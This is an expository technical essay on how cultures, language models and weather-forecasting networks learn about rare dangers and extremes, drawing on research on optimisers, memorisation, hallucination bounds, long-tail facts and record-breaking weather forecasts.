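|---|---|---|
| Own life only | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 lives, every harm told | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A million lives, 1 harm in 100 written down | 3 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| A million lives, every harm written down | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In the running case, the village can expect about 30 harms, which is enough for everyone to know of the danger. The rarest danger the village will probably hear about has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which happens to equal the decision threshold. So at these stakes, the corpus would mostly add dangers too improbable to be worth avoiding.

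The corpus has an advantage when the stakes are higher or the exposures fewer. If the loss were 100 million instead of 100,000, the threshold would be 1 in 100 million, and the village would probably have no record of many dangers worth avoiding. The village record can also miss dangers in things people do only a few times. If each villager has three operations under anaesthetic in a lifetime, the record covers 300 operations, and there is a 97 per cent chance that it includes no case of a fatal reaction that happens once in 10,000. A village also has no record of dangers found only elsewhere, such as the snakes of another continent.

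Counting words understates what a child gets from a culture, because a warning is much shorter than the experience behind it. "Don't eat the white berries" is five words, but it may rest on several deaths over a century. The child doesn't need to study accounts of those deaths to find what the victims had in common, because somebody has already done so.

Warnings can also be wrong, and a culture may have trouble finding out. If everyone in the village avoids the white berries, nobody will discover that they are harmless, so the hot stove effect can affect a whole village. A corpus that also contains recipes from a village where people eat the berries could correct the mistake. But the learner still has to decide which village to believe, and whether both villages mean the same plant.

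### Whether culture is faster than genes

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives a rough estimate of how much faster people can pass on what they learn through culture than through genes. When most animals die, what they learned is lost, and only the small genetic changes from selection carry over. People pass some of their learning directly to the next generation.

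Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person per generation. He supposes that only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture. That leaves the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, compared with one from natural selection. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

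This treats one brain update as worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks that is probably conservative, but it isn't for rare dangers. A person in the running case may make a billion updates, but an average life contains only 0.3 harms, and the updates made during safe exposures contain almost no information about the danger. One generation of selection in a population of 10,000 acts on about 2,600 deaths. The number of harms in the record limits learning here, and selection and culture draw on the same harms.

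Culture's advantage over selection is speed. In the earlier example, an inherited tendency to avoid the action took about 34 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, or some 680 years at Pope's 20 years a generation. A warning could reach everyone within a year, but somebody has to notice what killed the victims and describe it correctly. Selection works even if nobody notices the cause, and it can favour people who avoid a poison for the wrong reason or for no reason.

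Pope was arguing more broadly against the idea that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did compared with other animals. He argues that the human jump came when people stopped losing nearly everything each generation learned, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove. He allows that AI systems could improve quickly by doing AI research or seeking out their own training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in 2023 that these routes could lead to much the same kind of jump, even if by a different mechanism.

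Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in 2025 that matters more for rare dangers. People built up science and technology without being given the data from outside, whereas a pretrained model starts from what people have already written. The model gets the results of cultural learning without going through the process that produced them. This is a great advantage when people have already met and recorded a danger, because the model can learn of the harm without anyone suffering it again. But the corpus may contain no accounts of a danger that comes with a new chemical or machine, and the model then has to infer the danger from similar cases or rely on someone to discover it.

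## How pretrained networks learn what is rare in their data

A model may not learn from accounts of a danger even when its corpus contains them. In pretraining, a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave that token. Training reduces the average loss over the corpus, so an item that makes up a fraction p of the tokens has weight p in that average.

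Suppose the key word in a warning about a berry comes up once in 100 million tokens. Raising the model's probability for that word from 1 to 50 per cent cuts the loss on that token by 3.9, but the average loss by only 0.00000004. If 1 token in 20 is "the", making it 1 per cent more probable each time it occurs cuts the average loss by 0.0005, over 10,000 times as much. Average loss can therefore fall for a long time before the model learns anything about the berry.

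### Frequency and the size of the gradient

The gradient determines how training changes the weights, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) states that the expected gradient from a fact is likewise proportional to the fact's frequency. A single appearance can still produce a large gradient, but the many updates on other text before the fact appears again can undo what the model learned.

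Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the slowdown with a toy problem. Each class of item has its own weight w, which should be 0, and a loss of w²/2. Training minimises the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the frequency π of its class. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the weight is

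(1 − απ)^t × its starting value.

With a step size of 1, the error on a class that makes up half the data halves at every step. The error on a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 items takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Larger steps help only a little, because above a step size of 4 the common class's error would grow at each step. Even at 4, the rare class's error would take about 1,700 steps to halve.

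### Optimisers and rare classes

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. An extreme version, sign descent, moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction reduces the loss. With sign descent, the frequency π cancels out in the toy problem, so the rare class improves as fast as the common one.

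Kunstner and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. When they trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They also built an image dataset in which half the images came from 10 common classes, with about 5,000 images each, and half from about 10,000 rare classes, with five each. Gradient descent learned the common half and almost nothing of the rare half, while Adam learned both.

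Rare words matter to developers because there are so many that together they make up much of the text. A single rare danger, by contrast, adds little to the overall loss. Kunstner and colleagues note that if a problem has only two classes and one makes up 1 per cent of the data, learning that class slowly has little effect on the overall loss.

Adam can also cause a model to underestimate the probability of rare tokens. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, considers a token that appears in, for example, one of every 100 training batches. The gradient pushes the token's probability up strongly in that batch and down slightly in the other 99. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Under sign descent, all 100 pushes have the same size, so the token's score keeps falling. Adam lies between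 the two. Its running average of squared gradients is largest just after the token appears, which shrinks the upward push, and then decays, which enlarges the downward ones.

Kar solved the case of a token that arrives at regular intervals, for a close relative of Adam. The predicted probability settles at a fraction

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

of the true frequency, where κ is the gap between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory, both in training steps. If the two are equal, the fraction is 0.77. If the gap is ten times as long, it is 0.03. In simulations, tokens that arrived at random did even worse when the gaps were long.

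In practice, the size of this problem depends on the batch size. With a memory of 20 steps and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token has a κ of 10 if it makes up about 1 in 820,000 tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, closer to what large developers use, that figure becomes about 1 in 800 million. A word such as "poisonous" is far too common to be affected, but the name of an obscure toxin might be rare enough. Kar's result is compatible with the earlier theory because Kar's bias comes from batches in which the token is missing, whereas Kunstner and colleagues analysed gradients computed from all the data at once, so every class was present at every step.

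Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix, splits each update into separate directions and gives every direction the same strength. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, argue that this suits the parts of a network that store facts. In a simple model of such a memory, each fact has its own direction, which is stronger in the gradient when the fact appears more often. Equalising the strengths therefore lets the memory learn rare facts at a rate closer to that of common ones.

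They tested this on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, a few of whom appeared very often while most appeared rarely. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all learned the frequently mentioned people almost perfectly. Adam did better than gradient descent on the rare ones, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. The theory behind this assumes that the network has a separate direction for every fact and that every fact contributes to every update. Real models probably meet neither condition, and no optimiser can strengthen a fact that is absent from the batch.

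### What a smooth loss curve hides

As a model or its training data grows, the model's average loss usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that many sudden gains can add up to this smooth curve. It assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate items, each either learned or not, and that the model learns them in order, starting with those that are useful most often.

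Suppose the kth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and the model learns an item once it has appeared a fixed number of times. With 100 times as much data, the model can learn items that are 100 times rarer, which gives it ten times as many items because frequency falls with the square of the rank. The items it hasn't learned have a combined frequency proportional to about 1/n, where n is the number learned, so the avoidable part of the loss falls to a tenth. Networks trained on artificial tasks with power-law frequencies showed this pattern. They learned each task abruptly, the rarer ones later, while the average loss fell smoothly.

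If this is right, a developer can predict a model's loss accurately without knowing which dangers it has learned about. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small networks on invented biographies in which each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, using either ordinary 16-bit arithmetic or a 4-bit format that takes less computing power. When the training data contained only biographies, the final losses differed by half a per cent, yet the 4-bit networks needed 1.32 times as many exposures to recall the same facts. When the biographies made up 7 per cent of a corpus of web text, the losses differed by about 2 per cent and the 4-bit networks needed 1.52 times as many exposures.

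The difference barely shows in the loss because the loss mostly measures common facts. Lu and Zhang divided the people into nine equal-sized groups, each appearing twice as often as the one before. The most frequent group supplied half of the facts in the test text, and the least frequent supplied 0.2 per cent. Once a network has learned the common facts, even a large delay in learning the rare ones hardly changes the average loss.

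### Why good accuracy can require memorising single examples

Rare items matter more to accuracy when there are very many of them. Vitaly Feldman (2020) worked out how much more in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He imagined data made up of many kinds of item, each with its own label, where knowing the label of one kind doesn't help with any other. If a learner fails to fit the kinds that it has seen exactly once, its extra error on new data is about

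τ × (number of such kinds it gets wrong),

where τ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared once.

A training set of 100,000 items might contain 10,000 kinds that each appear once. If each of those kinds makes up about 1 in 100,000 items overall, ignoring them adds 10 percentage points of error. But the same training set could also come from a million kinds that each make up 1 in 10 million items. Most of the kinds seen once would then never matter again, and ignoring them would add only 0.1 points. In a long-tailed data set, τ, the expected frequency of a kind seen once, is typically close to one divided by the number of examples, as in the first case, so a learner has to memorise single examples to get near the best possible accuracy.

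A network can't memorise only the useful examples, because a single example from a rare but real kind looks the same as a fluke or a labelling error. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) estimated which training images a network had memorised by checking whether it could still label each one correctly when that image was left out of training. Removing the memorised images from the training set lowered accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random.

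This helps with learning about rare dangers, because training a network for accuracy can favor memorizing a single accident report over ignoring it as noise. However, Feldman's calculation weights all errors equally. If one of the 10,000 kinds is deadly, forgetting it adds only 0.001 percentage points of error, the same as forgetting a harmless kind.

### Facts seen once and false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used the share of facts seen exactly once to predict how often a model hallucinates. This share estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next fact from the same source would be new. A calibrated model reproduces such frequencies, so about the same share of its statements should be new. But if the facts are arbitrary, such as people's birthdays, the model can't distinguish true new statements from false ones, and nearly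 all the possible ones are false.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, restate the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements is at least

(share seen once) − (calibration error) − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N).

Here N is the number of training documents, and m measures how heavily possible false statements outnumber true ones. Suppose a million documents each state one fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model is perfectly calibrated, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 19 per cent of the statements it generates will be false.

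The bound assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It does not rule out a model that avoids false statements by only repeating facts from its training data. Such a model is badly calibrated, since it assigns new facts zero probability.

The original bound concerned statements a model produces freely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang extended it to answers to questions, including "I don't know". If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. They added that later training might not fix this, because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

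Their remedy is to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and that a wrong answer will lose t/(1 − t) points. Here t is the same decision threshold as before. Suppose an edible mushroom brings a benefit of 1 and a poisonous one always causes the running case's harm of 100,000. The model should then call a mushroom edible only if the model is more than 99.999 per cent sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 99,999 points for a wrong answer.

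The same reasoning implies that a model cannot discover anything, since it treats every unseen statement as a blind guess. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a reasonable chance of being true. If a fraction γ of the candidates a model proposes are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false candidate. The limits on both discoveries and false candidates rise when more facts have been seen only once, because more facts remain to be found.

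To test this, they trained two open models to propose a material's formula from a description of its structure and properties, and tested them on materials that entered a database later. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. One model found 21.3 per cent of the test materials within 16 tries when that share was 0 per cent, and 27.8 per cent when it was 100 per cent. The gain remained when they held the number of different combinations fixed, so variety alone does not explain it. Training on the same examples three or five times removed the gain and made the model less well calibrated.

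On new materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, false proposals increased along with discoveries. That trade-off can be worthwhile for rare dangers. Suppose a model's warnings about untested plants are right one time in five and, as in the running case, a dangerous plant does harm once in every 10,000 times someone eats it. Eating a plant the model warns about then carries an average risk of 1 in 50,000. That is twice the decision threshold of 1 in 100,000, so people should heed the warnings even though four in five are false. But the experiment varied examples in fine-tuning, a short extra stage of training, so it isn't evidence that facts seen once in pretraining have the same effect.

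### How many appearances a fact needs

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25 per cent on questions with ten such documents to over 55 per cent on questions with 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, its accuracy fell on the questions those documents supported, so the relationship between document count and accuracy is at least partly causal.

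Their counts probably overstate how often each fact appeared in the training text, because a document can mention a person and a town without saying the person was born there. Researchers get exact counts by inventing facts and adding them to the training text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses this method on models with 360 million parameters. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, quickly up to about 300 exposures and then more slowly until it levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

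In Lu and Zhang's web-text experiment, networks rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. These networks may have needed fewer exposures than those tested with multiple-choice questions because their test was easier. They had to supply the next word after the opening of a sentence pattern from the training text, whereas a multiple-choice question presents the fact in a new form.

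Other evidence also suggests that recalling a sentence and using its content are separate abilities. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports on models that learn to answer a search query with the address of the right web page. A model with 600 million parameters that saw each pair of query and page 16 times ranked the right page first for 67 per cent of those queries. A model more than 20 times as large that saw each pair twice did so for 64 per cent. However, further repetition made the small model worse at new queries about pages from the same set. It scored 13.7 per cent before learning any of the pairs, 17.9 per cent after seeing each pair twice and 14.5 per cent after seeing each 16 times. Spreading the exposures over different queries for the same page did help.

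In the earlier example of a thousand lives, about three people wrote down the harm. By Lu and Zhang's figures, three accounts would be too few for a small network to learn from. A million lives would produce about 3,000 accounts, which should be plenty, especially because the writers would describe the danger in their own words. Many copies of a single warning across websites would have less effect than the same number of separately written accounts.

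These experiments used models far smaller than current ones, and current models probably need fewer exposures. Large models have improved at recalling obscure facts. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers, from memory alone, compared with 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the test doesn't record how often each fact appears in a model's training data, so we can't tell from it how many exposures these models need. Badhe and colleagues cite a study of rare diseases in which open models missed about 60 per cent of the diagnoses even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

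A model can also learn about a rare outcome that never appears in its output. To choose each word, many systems discard the least likely candidates, for example those that together account for the last 5 per cent of probability, and pick at random from the rest according to the model's probabilities. Badhe and colleagues point out that this can remove correct answers. If a model assigns a 1 per cent probability to the word that would begin a warning, such a system may never produce the warning.

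### Rare words and their more common relatives

A rare item is easier to learn when it has something in common with frequent ones. The LongTail-Swap test, which Algayres and colleagues built from the BabyLM corpora of 10 and 100 million words, measures this for individual words. It pairs a sensible sentence with one in which another word replaces the target, such as a cat sleeping on a mat and a boat sleeping on a mat. A model passes if it gives the sensible sentence the higher probability.

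Average accuracy fell by 21 percentage points from the most frequent words to the rarest for models trained on the smaller corpus, and by 16 for those trained on the larger one. But models did better than chance even on words they had seen once. They also did better on a word seen, say, four times if the rest of the corpus was larger, which suggests that they learned about the rare word partly from the common words around it.

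A network can also use the parts of a rare word. If it reads text letter by letter, it can learn from common verbs that "-ed" marks the past, and one such network lost little accuracy on the grammar of rare words. A network that treats every word as a single unit can't use these parts. When trained on the larger corpus, it performed at chance on the meaning of words it had seen once.

Another solution is to look the word up. When the researchers put one training sentence containing the rare word in front of the test sentence, accuracy on the rarest words rose by about 5 points on average, with no further training. Current systems that search the web can likewise use rare facts they have not memorised, if something prompts them to search.

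### Learning a construction after removing every example

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald tested whether a model can learn a rare construction from related ones alone. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and a number normally comes before an adjective. These phrases appear about 2,300 times in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in roughly one of every 5,000 utterances.

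Misra and Mahowald trained small models on the full corpus and on a copy from which they had removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" that they could detect. A model passed a test item only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days", so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 per cent of the items, and those trained on the reduced copy passed about 47 per cent.

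So direct examples helped, but the models learned about half of what they knew from something else. To find out what, the researchers also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", which likewise puts "a" before a plural noun. Without these phrases, models did worse on the construction they had never seen. In another version of the corpus, the researchers replaced the construction with an artificial one that put the same words in a different order. Models learned this less well, even though they saw examples of it, presumably because ordinary English has fewer similar phrases.

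Other researchers have found the same ability and its limits. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed many grammatical constructions from the training text, one at a time, and both transformers and an older type of network still did well on tests of the missing ones. Yao, Misra and colleagues (2025) studied the choice between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her". Models still preferred to put short, easy phrases first even when sentences of this kind in the training text gave no direct evidence for that order.

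Oba and colleagues (2024) got a more negative result with invented words. They added sentences containing a new word to the training data, then tested whether models correctly handled the word's grammar in other sentences. For some kinds of grammar, models failed even after training on many sentences that had the same structure as the test sentence but different words around the new one. Related evidence is therefore not always enough, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will be.

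### Putting a prior in through data

If a model can learn from related examples, a designer can supply them deliberately. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths used this method to give a neural network a Bayesian model's prior. This prior covers simple artificial languages, such as one in which every sentence repeats a pattern a certain number of times.

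They first drew many languages from the prior. For each language, the network started from a shared set of weights, trained on a few sentences, and was then tested on new sentences from the same language. After each test, the training procedure adjusted the shared starting weights so that the same brief training would give a better result. This is a practical form of the bias learning that Baxter analysed. The finished network could learn a new artificial language from a handful of sentences about as well as the Bayesian model and much faster. It could also learn from millions of words of real speech to children, which would be impractical for the Bayesian model. As expected with so much data, the prior gave it only a slight advantage over an ordinary network.

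TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables, takes all the known rows of a table as input and predicts the missing entries without changing its weights. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on millions of artificial tables, each generated from a random network of causes and effects, so its prior favours tables that such a network could have produced. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN made better predictions in a few seconds than a combination of the best earlier methods tuned for four hours.

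This training leads to Bayesian predictions because of the loss. Across all the artificial tasks that show the network the same data, the average loss, −ln q, is lowest when the probability q that the network assigns to each outcome equals the proportion of those tasks in which that outcome occurs. That proportion is the probability a Bayesian would calculate from the designer's prior and the same data.

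The same method could teach a network to be cautious about the plants in the earlier example, where one in five species with milky sap is dangerous. After 3,000 safe exposures, the correct risk on the next one is about 1 in 64,000. A designer could generate a million artificial species with that record, but the next exposure would be harmful in only about 16 of them. A network that learned from those outcomes alone would still estimate the risk with an error of about 25 per cent.

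The designer can avoid this problem because they know the true risk of every artificial plant. If the network learns to predict that risk instead of the outcome, a thousand artificial plants are enough to reduce the error to about 7 per cent. Artificial data can make rare harms easier to learn, but only those the designer thought to include. If none of the artificial plants with milky sap were dangerous, the network would learn that the sap is a sign of safety.

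### Dangers a model can infer and dangers it has to be told about

Some rare dangers, like the missing English construction, combine things that are common separately. Household bleach gives off toxic chlorine gas when it mixes with an acid. Suppose 100 products contain this kind of bleach and 100 are acidic. They make 10,000 dangerous pairs, most of which no writer has ever mentioned. A model that has learned what each of the 200 products contains, and that bleach and acid are dangerous together, can warn about any of the pairs.

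Other dangers are isolated facts. The death cap is a deadly mushroom that people sometimes mistake for the edible paddy straw mushroom. Even someone who knew everything else about the two could not easily work out which one kills people. A model has to read about each such species, preferably many times and in varied wording. Knowing which group a species belongs to can help, as with the plants with milky sap, but only if the group's members tend to share the danger.

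The hardest dangers to learn are exceptions to a pattern that suggests safety. Grapes are harmless to people, and most fruits that people feed their dogs are harmless too, but grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs. A model that had never read about this would probably infer that grapes are safe for dogs, and more text about healthy fruit would make it more confident in this dangerous mistake.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters ignorant of biological threats by removing related text from their pretraining data. The models scored close to chance on the questions that were hardest to answer by elimination, though their general abilities did not suffer. Apparently they couldn't reconstruct the missing knowledge from the rest of the corpus. But the filter removed whole documents, and with them much of the kind of related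 evidence that Misra and Mahowald's models learned from. A closer equivalent of Misra and Mahowald's experiment would remove every mention of one danger, such as mixing bleach with vinegar, and keep the chemistry that explains it.

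## Weather forecasting as a test of learning without built-in physics

Weather researchers removed the strongest storms from a neural network's training data, kept the weaker ones, and tested whether the network could still forecast a strong storm. Weather suits such tests because researchers know which years a network trained on and can remove events from them. They can also compare the network's forecasts with those of physics-based models for the same storms.

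A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and gives each cell a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. The equations apply to record winds as well as ordinary ones. But modellers have to approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud, and they tune those approximations to observations.

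A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the recent state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors over decades of past weather. To forecast ten days ahead, the network makes 40 such predictions, each starting from the one before.

Learned models have no physical equations built in, but they still depend on physics indirectly. Most of them train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that physics-based systems usually supply the starting conditions for learned forecasts too.

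### Removing the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, to study "gray swans", events that are possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The 2022 paper *FourCastNet* had reported that the original network predicted the rapid fall in pressure as Hurricane Michael grew from a tropical depression to a Category 5 hurricane in about 72 hours.

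In the paper's 2024 preprint, the researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained another on the same years with all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, and others with those storms removed only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All versions of the network forecast global weather about equally well, but Sun and colleagues found that the one trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, which were stronger than any in its training data. Versions trained without the strong storms of just one ocean basin showed promise at forecasting strong storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

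This is good evidence because the versions differed only in their training data. If Category 5 storms are hard to forecast for other reasons, the version trained on everything faced the same difficulty. However, the test was severe, because the network had to extrapolate from sustained winds of at most 110 miles an hour, the top of Category 2, to at least 157, the bottom of Category 5. A storm slightly stronger than any on record might be easier to forecast. FourCastNet is also old by the standards of this field, and a newer model might do better.

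### Records in one place and records anywhere

On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, as Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The wettest station in the country recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours. The neural network GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead, even though it brought about twice as much rain as any storm in the region in GraphCast's training data.

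Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast had learned from similar storms in other parts of the world, which they call translocation. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) concludes more generally that when a model is trained on the whole globe, its training data may already include events similar to one that sets a local record.

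Transfer between regions helps because it combines data from many places, much as a training corpus combines the experiences of many people. A storm that comes once a century to one region has about a two in three chance of being absent from 39 years of data. If ten regions get such storms independently, the chance that at least one region had such a storm in those years is 98 per cent. But a network can use a storm in one region to forecast storms in another only if the atmosphere behaves in much the same way in both, and pooling can't provide examples of storms stronger than any that occurred on Earth in those years.

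### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used a very large sample instead of case studies. They found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each land cell of a global grid and each calendar month, then collected every value from 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can set many records because it covers many cells.

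Across all weather in 2020, three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, usually had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, except that Pangu-Weather did not beat it on temperature. On record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead.

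The learned models also predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors hardly grew with the margin on cold records, and on heat and wind records they grew much less than the learned models' errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

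### Why a perfect forecast can look too cautious

Two teams disputed that conclusion in October 2026: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, in *Beyond the record*. Both point out that training rewards the three networks for predicting the average of all the ways the weather might develop. That average is milder than the most extreme possibilities, so a forecast of it will usually be too mild on days that turn out to be extreme.

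Suppose the predictable part of an afternoon's temperature varies around 30°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, and an unpredictable part adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of 1°C. Both follow bell curves. The best possible forecast of the average is the predictable part. The unpredictable part contributes a tenth of the total variance, 1/(9 + 1), so on afternoons that reach x degrees above 30 the forecast is on average

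x / 10

degrees too low. That is 1°C at 40°C and 1.2°C at 42°C. The error grows in a straight line, as Zhang and colleagues found, although this forecaster has no difficulty with extrapolation. The same forecaster would also predict only about 55 afternoons above 40°C for every 100 that occur.

HRES simulates one way the weather might develop, without averaging, so it should produce records about as often as they happen. Both teams therefore argue that comparing it with an average is unfair. Averaging explains why the networks predicted too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. In the example, a simulation that drew the unpredictable part at random would also be x/10 too low on average, and its individual errors would be larger. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as finer detail, a tendency to forecast temperatures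 that are too high, or being scored against data that favoured it.

The choice of reference data does affect how the networks compare with HRES. Zhang and colleagues scored the networks against ERA5 but HRES against the starting conditions of ECMWF's own forecasts, a common practice meant to be fair to both. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against the same data, using each dataset in turn. In two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records of 2020, the three networks had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against ECMWF's starting conditions. HRES predicted the strength of record winds more accurately whichever dataset was used.

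Zhang and colleagues had made a similar check themselves by scoring HRES and the operational version of GraphCast against the same starting conditions. HRES was still more accurate on the records, even though GraphCast had received extra training on those conditions for 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. The evidence that HRES was better is therefore fairly strong for wind and unsettled for temperature. The growing error does not show, for either variable, that the networks could not extrapolate.

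### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A forecaster can avoid this problem by running a model many times and predicting a range of outcomes. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members, each starting from slightly different conditions. Newer learned models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, also produce ensembles. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have the same trouble with record-breaking weather because they train on the same history.

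For heat, however, Wessel and colleagues found that GenCast and FGN missed fewer records than the physics-based ensemble. They compared forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 with ECMWF's starting conditions. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

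Much of that failure occurred because the physics-based ensemble's range was too narrow, which had little to do with extremes. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction based on the ensemble's forecasts from two ordinary years, 2018 and 2019, the share of records above every member fell to between 9 and 16 per cent. The learned models still had better Brier scores for records than the corrected ensemble. They also beat the uncorrected ensemble when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

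Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one, also for 2022 but mostly with ERA5 data. Their main score penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better on heat records and 34 to 41 per cent better on cold records. At ten days, their advantage on heat records was 2 to 10 per cent. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

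The learned ensembles' advantage on heat grew for thresholds further beyond the old record. At two standard deviations beyond it, they scored 55 to 62 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble in forecasts two days ahead. But the temperature went that far in only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often, so the learned ensembles could score much better by giving fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases when the heat did occur, FGN's forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ones.

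That last comparison favours a forecaster who warns too often, so it does not show that FGN is worse, only that a model can have a better overall score without forecasting the disaster better. Neither score accounts for the harm of a missed heatwave relative to that of a false alarm, which determines how likely a heatwave must be before planners should evacuate people or open a shelter.

Which cases count as weather records also depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's starting conditions, using the same limits, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. A network's measured skill on records can therefore rise or fall depending on which dataset defines them.

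Both studies leave open whether learned models can extrapolate, as their authors acknowledge. The temperatures that broke London's record in July 2022 would not have been a record in southern Spain. A network trained on the whole world could have used what it had learned from other regions, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai.

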